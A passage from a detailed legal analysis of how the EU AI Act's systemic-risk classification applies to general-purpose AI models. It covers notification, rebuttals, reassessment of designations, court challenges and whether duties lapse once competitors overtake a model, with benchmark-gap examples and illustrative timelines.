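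The two versions of the notification reading give opposite answers from 2025 onwards. Most new models are notified within months of being placed on the market, but for a legacy model the gap can be three years. The Act will apply to legacy models from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If that includes the duty to notify, Meta could wait until then to notify, and under paragraph 39 the Commission would compare Llama with the frontier of 2027. This is an inference, because the Guidelines give no separate notification date for legacy models, but it follows fairly directly from the text.

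Delaying the comparison could matter more for a legacy model that was closer to the frontier. Grok 3 was about 11 points behind in August 2025, so it is somewhat debatable whether it had fallen behind the frontier by then. The projected gap is about 37 points by August 2027.

The notification and continuous readings give different results for a newer model, GPT-5, which led the index with 150 points when it came out in August 2025. If OpenAI notified it around that time, it is in the class permanently on the notification reading. GPT-5 was 12.5 points behind the frontier a year later and will be about 26 points behind in August 2027. On the continuous reading, it would leave the class at some point as the gap grew, but nobody could give the day, because the Act does not define how large the gap has to be.

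### Leaving the class without becoming safer

The main objection to the continuous reading is that a model could leave the class without becoming any safer. If a competitor releases a much better model, the older one still has the same weights, users and potential for misuse. The competitor's release seems a poor reason to stop assessing the older model's risks, at least if that model can still do serious harm.

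The legal reply is that the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the class was never meant to contain every dangerous model. The Commission can designate models outside the class that still matter under Annex XIII. In its earlier questions and answers, the Commission says that a model below the state of the art could pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). The Commission could therefore decide to keep an overtaken model with many millions of users under the extra duties.

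This reply is only partly successful. According to the opening of Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page, the criteria serve to establish capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those set out in Article 51(1), point (a)". If the level in point (a) has risen, an overtaken model no longer has equivalent capabilities, and the Commission has to rely on equivalent impact. That is manageable for a popular model but harder for one with few users and one dangerous skill.

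Recital 111 might help the Commission because it words the comparison differently. Under the recital, a model's capabilities or impact need to be equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could argue that a model above it still qualifies after being overtaken. But this reading would make designation almost automatic for such models, and a recital cannot override the wording of an article.

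Designation also shifts the work, because the Commission has to justify each decision itself and cannot simply rely on a presumption.

### If the leading models were withdrawn

A moving standard could in principle fall. A company might withdraw its best model after a serious incident, or the Commission might order a recall. If the frontier included only models currently on sale, an older model could then count as one of the most advanced again without having changed.

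The word "recorded" in the definition supports the opposite reading. A capability measured in a model remains on record after the model is no longer available. In its questions and answers, the Commission refers to the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models "so far", which suggests a maximum that can rise but not fall. The phrase "at that point in time" in the same document is less clear, since it could refer to the models available on that day.

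Withdrawing a model from the EU alone should make even less difference, because the definition is not limited to models on the EU market. However, Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so an unreleased prototype probably does not raise the standard.

In practice, withdrawals would have little effect. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, the standard would hardly have moved, because its Claude Opus 5 was less than a point behind. Llama 3.1 405B would return to the frontier only if almost every leading model since June 2024 were withdrawn.

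### Which reading has the best support

Legal commentary is little help in choosing between the readings. The law firm DLA Piper describes "the most advanced models" as a standard "left deliberately broad on the basis that it is expected to evolve", and notes that the Commission has wide discretion in applying it. An evolving standard is hard to reconcile with the adoption reading, but the firm does not choose between the other two.

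The case against the adoption reading is strong. That reading conflicts with paragraph 38, fits poorly with Article 51(3), and relies on a phrase in recital 111 that concerns something else.

For a rebuttal, the notification date has the best support, from Article 52(2), recital 112 and paragraph 39. A provider preparing a notification should therefore compare its model with the frontier on that date. Comparison at market placement has much less support. The main argument for it is practical, because a finished model is easier to test than a planned one.

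For a model already in the class, the continuous reading interprets the definition somewhat better. It gives the present tense of Article 51(1) its ordinary meaning and matches the Commission's description of a class whose members may change. But this support is tentative, because the clearest statement of it comes from an older, non-binding document, and the Act contains no procedure for repeating the comparison once a provider has notified without contesting its model's status. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice addresses the point, a provider that stops complying because its model has been overtaken takes a considerable risk.

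## Arguing at notification that a model is not at the frontier

The Act gives a provider one explicit chance to argue that a model above the 10^25 FLOP line should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. Under Article 52(2), the provider can attach its arguments to the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the frontier as of the notification date. The provider has to supply most of the evidence, often before the model is finished, and filing the arguments doesn't suspend any of its duties.

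### From the estimate to the decision

Once a provider estimates that a planned model will exceed the line, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, which leaves little time to assemble technical evidence. A provider that intends to contest the classification should therefore prepare its arguments while planning the training run.

A provider whose estimate is below the line must keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. If later fine-tuning takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission. By then it has a finished model and can submit measured results instead of forecasts.

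Providers must send these documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission uses to keep submissions confidential. A company based outside the EU can file through its authorised representative.

The Commission then decides whether to accept the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear the provider's response and give the provider access to its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. The provider has these rights under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final decision must include reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

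Neither the Act nor the Guidelines set a deadline for that decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed procedures only for the Commission's own evaluations of models and for proceedings that can end in a fine. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, but no minimum response time is guaranteed after a draft rejection. The Charter requires EU institutions to act within a reasonable time, but this doesn't give a company a specific date to plan a release around.

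### The evidence to attach

Under paragraph 35 of the Guidelines, the European Commission wants as evidence whatever the provider knows at notification about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains several small models in the same way, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the planned model.

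The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capability, such as:

- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selects and processes its data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- the tools the model is likely to use;
- the expected context length, meaning how much material the model can take in at once.

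Some of these details could weaken the provider's case. A model that can run code or search the web may do much more than its scores without tools suggest. A description of the training techniques should also show whether the model was distilled from a larger one. If it was, its compute total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

In paragraph 35, the Commission doesn't specify which benchmarks a provider should use or how hard it must try to get the best performance out of the model. This is a weakness because a provider contesting its status benefits from low scores. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders similarly object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

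The Commission has the power to evaluate models itself. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can request access to a model's weights and source code. It is less clear that the Commission could use this power just to check a rebuttal, and it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Who has to prove what

The provider must produce evidence against the presumption. The law firm Orrick interprets the text the same way in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the final Guidelines with the consultation draft. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated if the provider has failed to demonstrate that its model does not present systemic risks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the provider's argument fails, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is at the frontier.

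The required strength of the evidence is less clear, because the Act and the Guidelines describe it differently. Article 52(2) of the Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks. In paragraph 37 of the Guidelines, the European Commission asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

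Calling a presumption into question normally takes less than disproving it, which helps the provider. But "manifestly" makes the test stricter, since it suggests that the doubt must be plain from the evidence and not depend on a close technical argument. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, has a similar test, but "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. A provider could object that the Commission can't add a requirement through non-binding guidelines, but this would probably achieve little because "demonstrate" is already a demanding standard.

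In practice, the size of the gap may matter more than the wording. A gap of two or three points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping confidence intervals, would hardly call the presumption manifestly into question, but a gap of 25 points on several measures could well do so.

The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The presumption is an inference from compute to capability, and more compute generally makes that inference stronger. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used only slightly more compute than one trained with 9 × 10^24, to which the presumption doesn't apply. Grok 3 used 46 times the threshold amount, so its provider would need a much stronger argument, even though the model has fallen well behind the frontier.

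However, a model can be far above a fixed threshold and still be well behind the frontier. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used ten times the threshold amount, but only a fifth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A provider should give both figures so that the Commission does not consider the first alone.

### Why the argument gets stronger

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP used a little under a third as much compute as the largest known run. Since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, that share has been about 3%. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the share is now about 0.3%. That amount of compute is therefore now much weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

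A provider can point out that the threshold no longer serves its purpose very well if it catches models trained with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. Under Recital 111, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The European Commission has also said that updates to the threshold are meant to ensure that it continues to "single out the most advanced models".

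Better training methods make a new model of this size more capable than one from 2024, but the leading developers use these methods too, so the new model should still be well behind theirs. The argument is weaker if the provider has closed part of the gap in another way, such as by distilling a stronger model.

### Limits in the text

Under Article 52(2), a model above the line can stay out of the class only "exceptionally", yet many models now pass the line. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. If most of those models are far behind the frontier, successful rebuttals could become normal.

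The Commission could therefore argue that Article 52(2) is for unusual models, and that an outdated threshold should be fixed by changing it. The provider has a fairly good answer. In paragraph 33 of its Guidelines, the Commission accepts that although models above the threshold typically present systemic risks, "there may be cases where this is not so", and it doesn't limit the number of such cases. Whether a model has high-impact capabilities also doesn't depend on how many other providers could make the same argument.

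The requirement that a model be harmless "due to its specific characteristics" is easier to meet for a new, modest model than for an old one that competitors have overtaken. The new model's size, data and range of inputs are its own characteristics, and they explain why it was never at the frontier.

In paragraph 40, the Commission rules out arguments that a model presents no systemic risks because the provider has put mitigations in place or plans to. It reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons can therefore help the provider comply with Article 55, but it can't remove the model from the systemic-risk class.

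This leaves little room for the other argument the Act allows, that a model has high-impact capabilities but still presents no systemic risks. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a provider may rely on "other reasons" besides a lack of capability, but gives no examples. One borderline case is a developer that removes dangerous biology papers from its training data. The Commission might call this a mitigation, or it might treat it as data selection that leaves the model less capable, which is relevant under paragraph 35. If the Commission took the second view, the developer would still have to address the model's other strengths.

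Low compute doesn't help a provider's case if the model is strong. A provider with a model as efficient as DeepSeek-R1 but just above the 10^25 FLOP line would have a favourable compute ratio, but the evidence on capability would count against it. The Commission considers both compute and capability, but the legal definition refers only to capability.

### What happens to the duties

If the European Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model is in the class, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). A company that waited for the decision before starting its risk assessment may therefore have been in breach for months.

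If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but they still apply to the period before that. A provider could object that the duties never applied, because a model without high-impact capabilities never met the condition. The Commission would probably reply that the presumption stands until a provider rebuts it, so the provider should keep complying until it receives the decision.

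The European Commission says in its FAQ that the duties start when a model meets the compute threshold, but a company may have to notify while it is still planning the training run. On that reading, the Commission could accept, before the duties start, the company's argument that the model is not at the frontier. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the Commission has no deadline for its decision and counts the start of pre-training as part of the lifecycle over which providers must assess systemic risks.

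If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. If the model is genuinely open-source, the provider should regain the exemptions that systemic-risk models lose.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they will. It must also do so if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then change the acceptance to a rejection. For a model accepted on the basis of forecasts, test results much better than the forecasts would presumably count as a substantial change, and later fine-tuning might too.

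The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII, for example if it has a large enough impact.

### A model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a text-only model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Fine-tuning and private synthetic data add about 0.06 × 10^25, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. Even if the company has overestimated by the 30% that the Commission tolerates, the true total is above the line, so the company has to notify. It does so in December 2026.

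The company has trained several smaller models on the same data. It uses them to forecast the planned model's scores on Epoch AI's general index and on the versions for mathematics and software engineering. The forecasts in this example are invented, but the leading scores are real.

| Measure | Forecast for the planned model | Leading score, September 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 141 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 25 |
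| Mathematics | 143 | 170 (GPT-6 Astra) | 27 |
| Software engineering | 145 | 167 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 22 |

A short version of its argument might run as follows:

> The model's estimated training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% above the threshold and about 3% of the estimate for Grok 4. The company forecasts a score of 141 on the general index, with a 90% range of 135 to 147. The leading model scores 166. The frontier reached 141 in December 2024, and GPT-5 exceeded the top of the forecast range in August 2025. The model is also more than 20 points behind in mathematics and software engineering. The forecasts include the company's planned fine-tuning, a code interpreter and web search. The company has not distilled the model from a larger one. The annexes give the architecture, data, training methods, context length and full test results for the smaller models. This evidence manifestly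 calls into question the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The model therefore does not present systemic risks within the meaning of Article 3(65).

The Commission would probably spend little time on the compute, because the total is close to the line and the ratio to Grok 4 would still be about 11 if Epoch AI had overestimated Grok 4's compute by a factor of three. It would have more questions about the forecasts. It might ask how well the company's earlier forecasts matched its finished models, and whether the fine-tuning includes the reasoning training that has raised scores so much since 2024. It might also ask for the leading models' scores from the current edition of the index.

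A company in this position could lose on several grounds, most likely the quality of its forecasts. Small models can be a poor guide to what a larger one will do after fine-tuning, so the company needs to show that even an unexpectedly good result would leave its model well behind. The top estimate of 147 still leaves a gap of 19 points, which is a fairly comfortable margin.

Another weakness is that none of the three measures covers biology or cyber attacks, which are among the risks the Commission named when enforcement began. If the model were close to the leaders at finding software vulnerabilities, a low general score would not be enough to show that it is behind the frontier. The company should therefore add results from both fields, even though Article 52(2) doesn't explicitly require them.

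The Commission could also rely on the word "exceptionally" and object that dozens of companies could file nearly the same document. That would be a weak reason for rejection on its own, but it might make the Commission cautious about the first decision, which other companies would study closely.

On these figures, the company should have a good chance. Its chance would be much worse if the same training run were likely to produce a score of 157, about the level of Kimi K3. The compute ratio would be the same, but the model would be only nine points behind the leader and less than a year behind the frontier. The Commission could reasonably find that such evidence does not manifestly call the presumption into question.

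The company would still have to prepare for the extra duties while it waited for the Commission's decision. Its model would pass 10^25 FLOP roughly two-thirds of the way through pre-training. If the Commission had not decided by then, the company would need its risk assessment, incident reporting and security measures in place.

### No publicly known rebuttal

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a provider filing a rebuttal under Article 52(2) or of the Commission deciding one. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues with them since 2025, but does not give the number of notifications. The publicly known formal steps are requests for information, such as those of August 2026 that Mondaq describes. In November,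 Uuk reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

A provider may have tried this argument even though there is no public record of it. Submissions through EU SEND are confidential, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not its decisions on rebuttals. A model's absence from that list would be weak evidence of a successful rebuttal, since its provider might never have notified the Commission.

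Rebuttals may also be rare so far because the developers of the leading models cannot credibly argue that their newest models are behind the frontier. Many of the older models for which providers could make a good argument are legacy models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The providers most likely to have filed a rebuttal already are those that have released a modest new model just above the line since August 2025.

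## Asking the Commission to reassess a designation

The rebuttal concerns a model's status when the provider notifies the Commission. The Act gives providers only one way to request a later review of that status, and it covers a fairly small group of models. Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask for reassessment of a model that the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria. The provider has to wait six months before asking, the Commission can decline, and the extra duties continue in the meantime.

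### What Article 52(5) requires

Only the provider of the designated model can make the request; a customer or industry association can't make it on the provider's behalf. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision".

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines define "objective", "detailed" or "new". "Objective" most naturally refers to evidence that other people can check, such as published benchmark results or an independent evaluation. "Detailed" suggests figures for the specific model, since a general remark that AI has improved would apply equally to every designated model.

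To count as "new", a reason must have arisen after the designation decision. A competitor's later release clearly qualifies. A mistake in the Commission's original reasoning does not, because it was already there on the day of the decision, and the provider has to take it to court instead. New evidence about an old fact is a harder case. Suppose an independent laboratory shows, eight months after the designation, that the model was never as good at cyber attacks as the Commission believed. The test is new, but it reveals a weakness the model already had when it was designated. It would be odd for the Commission to ignore reliable evidence, but a provider would be safer if it could also point to a change since the decision.

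The Commission must consider the request ("shall take the request into account") but can choose whether to act on it ("may decide to reassess"). The article sets no deadline for either step. It also doesn't require the Commission to lift the designation if the model no longer presents systemic risks, although a reassessment would have little purpose if the Commission kept the designation anyway.

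If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If the Commission declines to reassess, the text sets no waiting period, so the provider could in principle file a new request the next day, though it would presumably need to add something to get a different answer.

Even for a second request, the reasons only have to be newer than the original designation. If the rule is read literally, a provider could repeat reasons that the Commission rejected six months earlier. The European Commission restates the rule in paragraph 47 of the Guidelines without addressing this.

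The July 2026 procedural regulation doesn't cover designations or reassessments, so the provider has to rely on the EU Charter. The Guidelines mention the Charter rights to be heard and to see the file only for rejected rebuttals, but these rights apply whenever an EU institution is about to take an individual decision against someone. That should include a designation and probably a decision to maintain one.

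### Models outside the procedure

Article 52(5) refers only to designations under Article 52(4). By its terms, it leaves out:

- models that entered the class when their providers notified the Commission and did not contest their status;
- models whose rebuttal the Commission rejected, since Article 52(3) puts them in the class without any designation;
- models that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because the provider failed to notify.

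These groups probably include nearly every model in the class today. Whether their duties can end in some other way is a separate question.

If a model is above the line and its provider hasn't notified the Commission, the Commission can designate it under Article 52(1) or Article 52(4). The choice affects both when the duties start and whether the provider can ask for a reassessment. A provider that receives a designation decision should therefore first check which article the decision relies on.

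A successful request also removes only the designation. If the model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption in Article 51(2) still applies unless the Commission has already accepted a rebuttal. The procedure is most useful for a capable model below that threshold, such as a future equivalent of DeepSeek-R1. It could also help a provider if the Commission accepted its rebuttal but later designated the same model for another reason, such as its number of users.

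### Annex XIII, criterion by criterion

Under recital 111, the European Commission has to base a designation on an "overall assessment" of the criteria. None of them has a fixed weight, and the Commission can designate a model that is unremarkable on several. The annex, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, has seven criteria:

| Point | Criterion | What can change after designation |
|---|---|---|
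| (a) | Number of parameters | Nothing, for a given set of weights |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Nothing, unless the provider trains the model further |
| (c) | Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | The compute total can only rise |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art level for each type | The state-of-the-art level rises with the frontier |
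| (e) | Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | The model falls behind on benchmarks, but better tools can make it more capable |
| (f) | Reach in the EU market, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users | The number of users can rise or fall |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The number of users can rise or fall |

The first three criteria describe how the provider built the model and don't mention other models. A provider can still argue that the same figures are now weaker evidence of high capability, though this doesn't change the criteria. For example, a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP uses nearly 40% of the compute estimated for GPT-4, but under 2% of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

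Point (d) is the annex's clearest reference to a level that changes over time, because it mentions state-of-the-art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality (type of input or output, such as text or images). The Commission has not yet set any such thresholds, so a provider has to propose its own comparison. The point also gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. If the Commission designated a model for its capabilities with biological sequences, the provider would gain little by showing that newer models write better code.

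Point (e) can help or hurt a request to reassess an overtaken model. The model's benchmark scores stay much the same while the leading scores rise. However, developers keep improving the software that lets models use tools, and an old model can often use the newer software too. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A provider should therefore repeat its tests with current tools before filing a request. If the model can now complete long tasks that it couldn't manage when the Commission designated it, the request could draw attention to a reason for keeping the designation.

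The two criteria on users do not directly depend on how close a model is to the frontier. Providers often cut the price of an older model, and companies that have built a product on it may not want to switch, so it can gain users for some time after it is overtaken. But a provider can also move most users to a newer model almost immediately by changing the default in its chatbot.

Under point (f), the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Read literally, this includes every business that has ever had access, so the figure can never fall, which could be a problem for a provider whose customers have left. Counting only current users fits better with Article 52(5), under which the Commission considers whether the model "still" presents systemic risks.

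Published user numbers may not show whether use of a particular model has fallen. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT search had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. That figure covers the whole service, and OpenAI can change the models behind it at any time. A provider that bases its request for reassessment on falling use would need to count users separately for each model.

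Article 52(4) also allows the Commission to amend the annex by specifying and updating its criteria through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission removed or changed a criterion on which it had based a designation, that should count as a new reason too.

### Whether being overtaken is a new reason

If the Commission designated a model for its capabilities, being overtaken by competing models should count as a new reason to reassess it, because those models were released after the decision and anyone can check the published scores. The annex requires capabilities equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), and the Commission does not regard that level as fixed.

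Article 52(5) is in one respect more favourable to providers than the rebuttal rule. It doesn't require them to rely on the model's "specific characteristics", so they can point to what competitors have released since the decision.

A request that gives a new reason can still fail. In paragraph 47, the Commission expects the provider to explain why its model "no longer presents systemic risks", and the Commission could reply that a model with the same weights is as dangerous as before. It could also cite recital 111's reference to the set threshold, though that argument is weaker.

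If the Commission designated the model for its reach, the provider would need to show that the number of users, or the model's importance to the products built on it, has fallen. Falling behind on benchmarks is mostly irrelevant, and the gap may not be new, because the model may already have been well behind on the day of the decision.

The provider should answer each reason given in the designation decision. Arguing that newer models are much better is probably too general. A stronger argument would be that the model was 5 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's general index at designation and is now 22 points behind, that it has also fallen behind in the fields the Commission named, and that its registered business users have dropped from 14,000 to 6,000. These figures are invented, but a provider could measure the real ones.

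### A calendar for one designation

Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and informs the provider on 1 March 2027. The model is 5 points behind the leader on the index, about as far behind as Kimi K3 was in August 2026. The table assumes that the leading score keeps rising by 14 points a year and that the Commission takes three months over each request. The three months are only illustrative, since the Commission has no deadline.

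| Date | Event | Projected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission designates the model and the extra duties begin | 5 points |
| 1 September 2027 | The provider can make its first request | 12 points |
| 1 December 2027 | The Commission completes a reassessment and maintains the designation | 15.5 points |
| 1 June 2028 | The provider can make its second request | 22.5 points |
| 1 September 2028 | The Commission lifts the designation | 26 points |

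On this timeline, the provider has to comply with the extra duties for 18 months. Article 52(5) does not suspend these duties while the Commission considers a request. A decision to lift the designation would presumably take effect when the Commission informs the provider, as it does for an accepted rebuttal, so the provider could still be fined for breaches before that date.

A request filed on the first possible day may come too early. A 12-point gap is significant, but the frontier was at the model's level less than a year before. If the Commission reassesses and maintains the designation, the provider can't ask again until June 2028. A provider that waited until December 2027 could show a 15.5-point gap and might get a favourable decision by March 2028, six months earlier than in the table.

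If the Commission instead declines to reassess in December 2027, the provider could make another request in January without waiting until June, perhaps with results from models released since the first request.

The six-month wait to request reassessment could end before the duties start for a legacy model. The wait runs from the designation decision, while the provider of a legacy model has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the Commission designated such a model in January 2027, its provider could therefore request reassessment in July. This follows from the dates in the Act, but the Guidelines don't discuss it.

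### Going to court

The provider can also challenge the designation in court. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification, plus ten days under the court's rules. For the model in the calendar, the deadline would be 11 May 2027, almost four months before the first possible reassessment request.

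A court challenge and a reassessment request cover different periods. The court judges a designation on the facts and law at the time the Commission made it, so a better model released in June can't help the provider show that a designation made in March was unlawful. A reassessment is for events after the decision. A provider that misses the court deadline can't restart it by requesting a reassessment, and probably can't challenge the designation later as a defence against a fine.

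If the court annuls a designation, the decision and the duties that depended on it are void from the beginning. The Commission can then make a new decision that corrects the error. The court cannot itself decide that the model falls outside the class, though it can cancel, reduce or increase fines.

The EU courts review some arguments against a Commission decision more closely than others. On complex technical questions, they normally ask whether the Commission made a manifest error and do not replace its assessment with their own. Even then, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, that the courts must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the conclusions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), it held that an institution with discretion must examine all the relevant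 aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

A provider would have a reasonable case if the Commission used an outdated leading score, counted all of a chatbot's users as users of one model, or ignored a criterion. Its case would be much weaker if it only objected that the Commission gave too much weight to autonomy and too little to benchmarks, because an overall assessment leaves that weighting largely to the Commission.

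Courts don't defer to the Commission on questions of law, including what the Act means. One such question is whether "equivalent" capabilities means equivalent to today's frontier or to the frontier on some earlier date. A provider whose model has fallen behind may therefore do better to argue about what "equivalent" means than about how far behind the model is.

A decision to maintain a designation after a reassessment is a new decision, so the provider has a new period to challenge it. In the calendar, that period would end on 11 February 2028. If the Commission refuses to reassess, it might argue that the refusal only confirms the original designation, which the provider can no longer challenge. The provider could answer that it relied on substantial new facts, which the EU courts accept as a reason to re-examine a final decision. Even if the provider won, the court would probably require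 the Commission only to reconsider the request properly, rather than to lift the designation.

If the Commission never replies, the provider can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the same treaty. The provider must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not stated its position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue, again with ten days added. In the calendar, a provider that had heard nothing by 1 December 2027 could send its formal letter that day and sue between 1 February and 11 April 2028. But the Commission can end the failure to act by refusing the request, and the provider would then have to challenge the refusal.

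None of these actions suspends the duties automatically. The provider can ask the court's president for a suspension, but it must show an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss is rarely enough. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, failed to obtain a suspension in February 2024 after the Commission designated it under the Digital Markets Act. The court dismissed its whole case that July, eight months after filing, under an expedited procedure. Many other cases take more than a year and a half. A provider whose model has been overtaken could easily get a result from a second reassessment request before the court gives judgment.

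### No known designation

The Commission does not appear to have published any designation under Article 52(4), any reassessment request, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its announcement that enforcement was starting, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't mention a designated model. Neither does the AI Office's account of its work before August 2026, which describes technical compliance dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice. A claim that the Commission has designated a particular model needs support from a Commission decision or the official list.

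Two events in 2026 are easy to confuse with an AI Act designation. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act at the end of August. That decision concerned an online service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That investigation concerns the companies' handling of their models and doesn't require a designation.

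The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but it may have had little reason to do so while the leading models were already above the line. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began.

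## Working out whether duties end for a model that was never designated

Most systemic-risk models are classified through the compute presumption rather than by designation, so the reassessment procedure doesn't cover them. The Act gives their providers no explicit way to have the classification removed once competitors' models have overtaken theirs.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, led Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025, a few days after the duties began to apply, but was 12.5 points behind a year later. If its compute is above the line and OpenAI notified the Commission without contesting the model's status, the extra duties probably continue until the Commission decides otherwise or the model goes out of use, although several become lighter as the model ages.

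### How long a model counts as the same model

In paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing through its "development, market availability, and use", but gives no end point. Under paragraph 24, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts for that whole lifecycle. The presumption doesn't expire either, since a model's compute total never falls. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI by saying that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

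These paragraphs do not establish that the extra duties are permanent, although a quick reading suggests it. Paragraph 22, which introduces the lifecycle rule, concerns providers of systemic-risk models, so the rule determines how long the duties last while a model is in the class. Using it to prove that a model can never leave the class would be circular. The Commission also accepts in paragraph 42 that a model can leave partway through its lifecycle, when a rebuttal succeeds.

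### Stopping when the model no longer qualifies

OpenAI's simplest argument would be that GPT-5's status lapsed automatically. A model enters the class by meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), without a European Commission decision, so it should leave the same way when it no longer meets that condition. This follows from the continuous reading of the definition, which has some support in the Commission's early questions and answers.

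The Guidelines suggest that a lack of capability isn't enough on its own to end the duties. When the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, a date that would otherwise be irrelevant. The presumption is another obstacle, because a provider that simply stops complying hasn't shown anyone its evidence against it.

OpenAI could wait and present that evidence if the Commission tried to fine it. Article 52(2) governs how a provider contests its classification with the Commission, but doesn't explicitly prevent the provider from arguing, in its defence against a fine, that its model had already left the class. The EU courts could then settle the question. This is a poor way to find out, because OpenAI would be risking up to 3% of its worldwide turnover to avoid the cost of supervising one old model.

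### Contesting the classification late

A provider might instead send the Commission a rebuttal a year or two after notifying. Article 52(2) allows arguments "with its notification" but doesn't expressly rule out later ones. The Commission is willing to consider later information, but this seems to apply to a rebuttal it is already assessing, not to a provider that never made one.

Notifying again would not help OpenAI much. GPT-5 would still be the same model after further training, and it already met the condition in 2025, so there would be no new event to notify. Only a new pre-training run would give OpenAI another chance to contest a classification, and only for the new model.

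In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter urged the Commission to establish a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. They didn't specifically mention models that fall behind after notification, but such a mechanism could cover them. The Commission could probably create it by revising the Guidelines, since Article 52(2) does not forbid late arguments, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

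### Asking the Commission to reopen a decision

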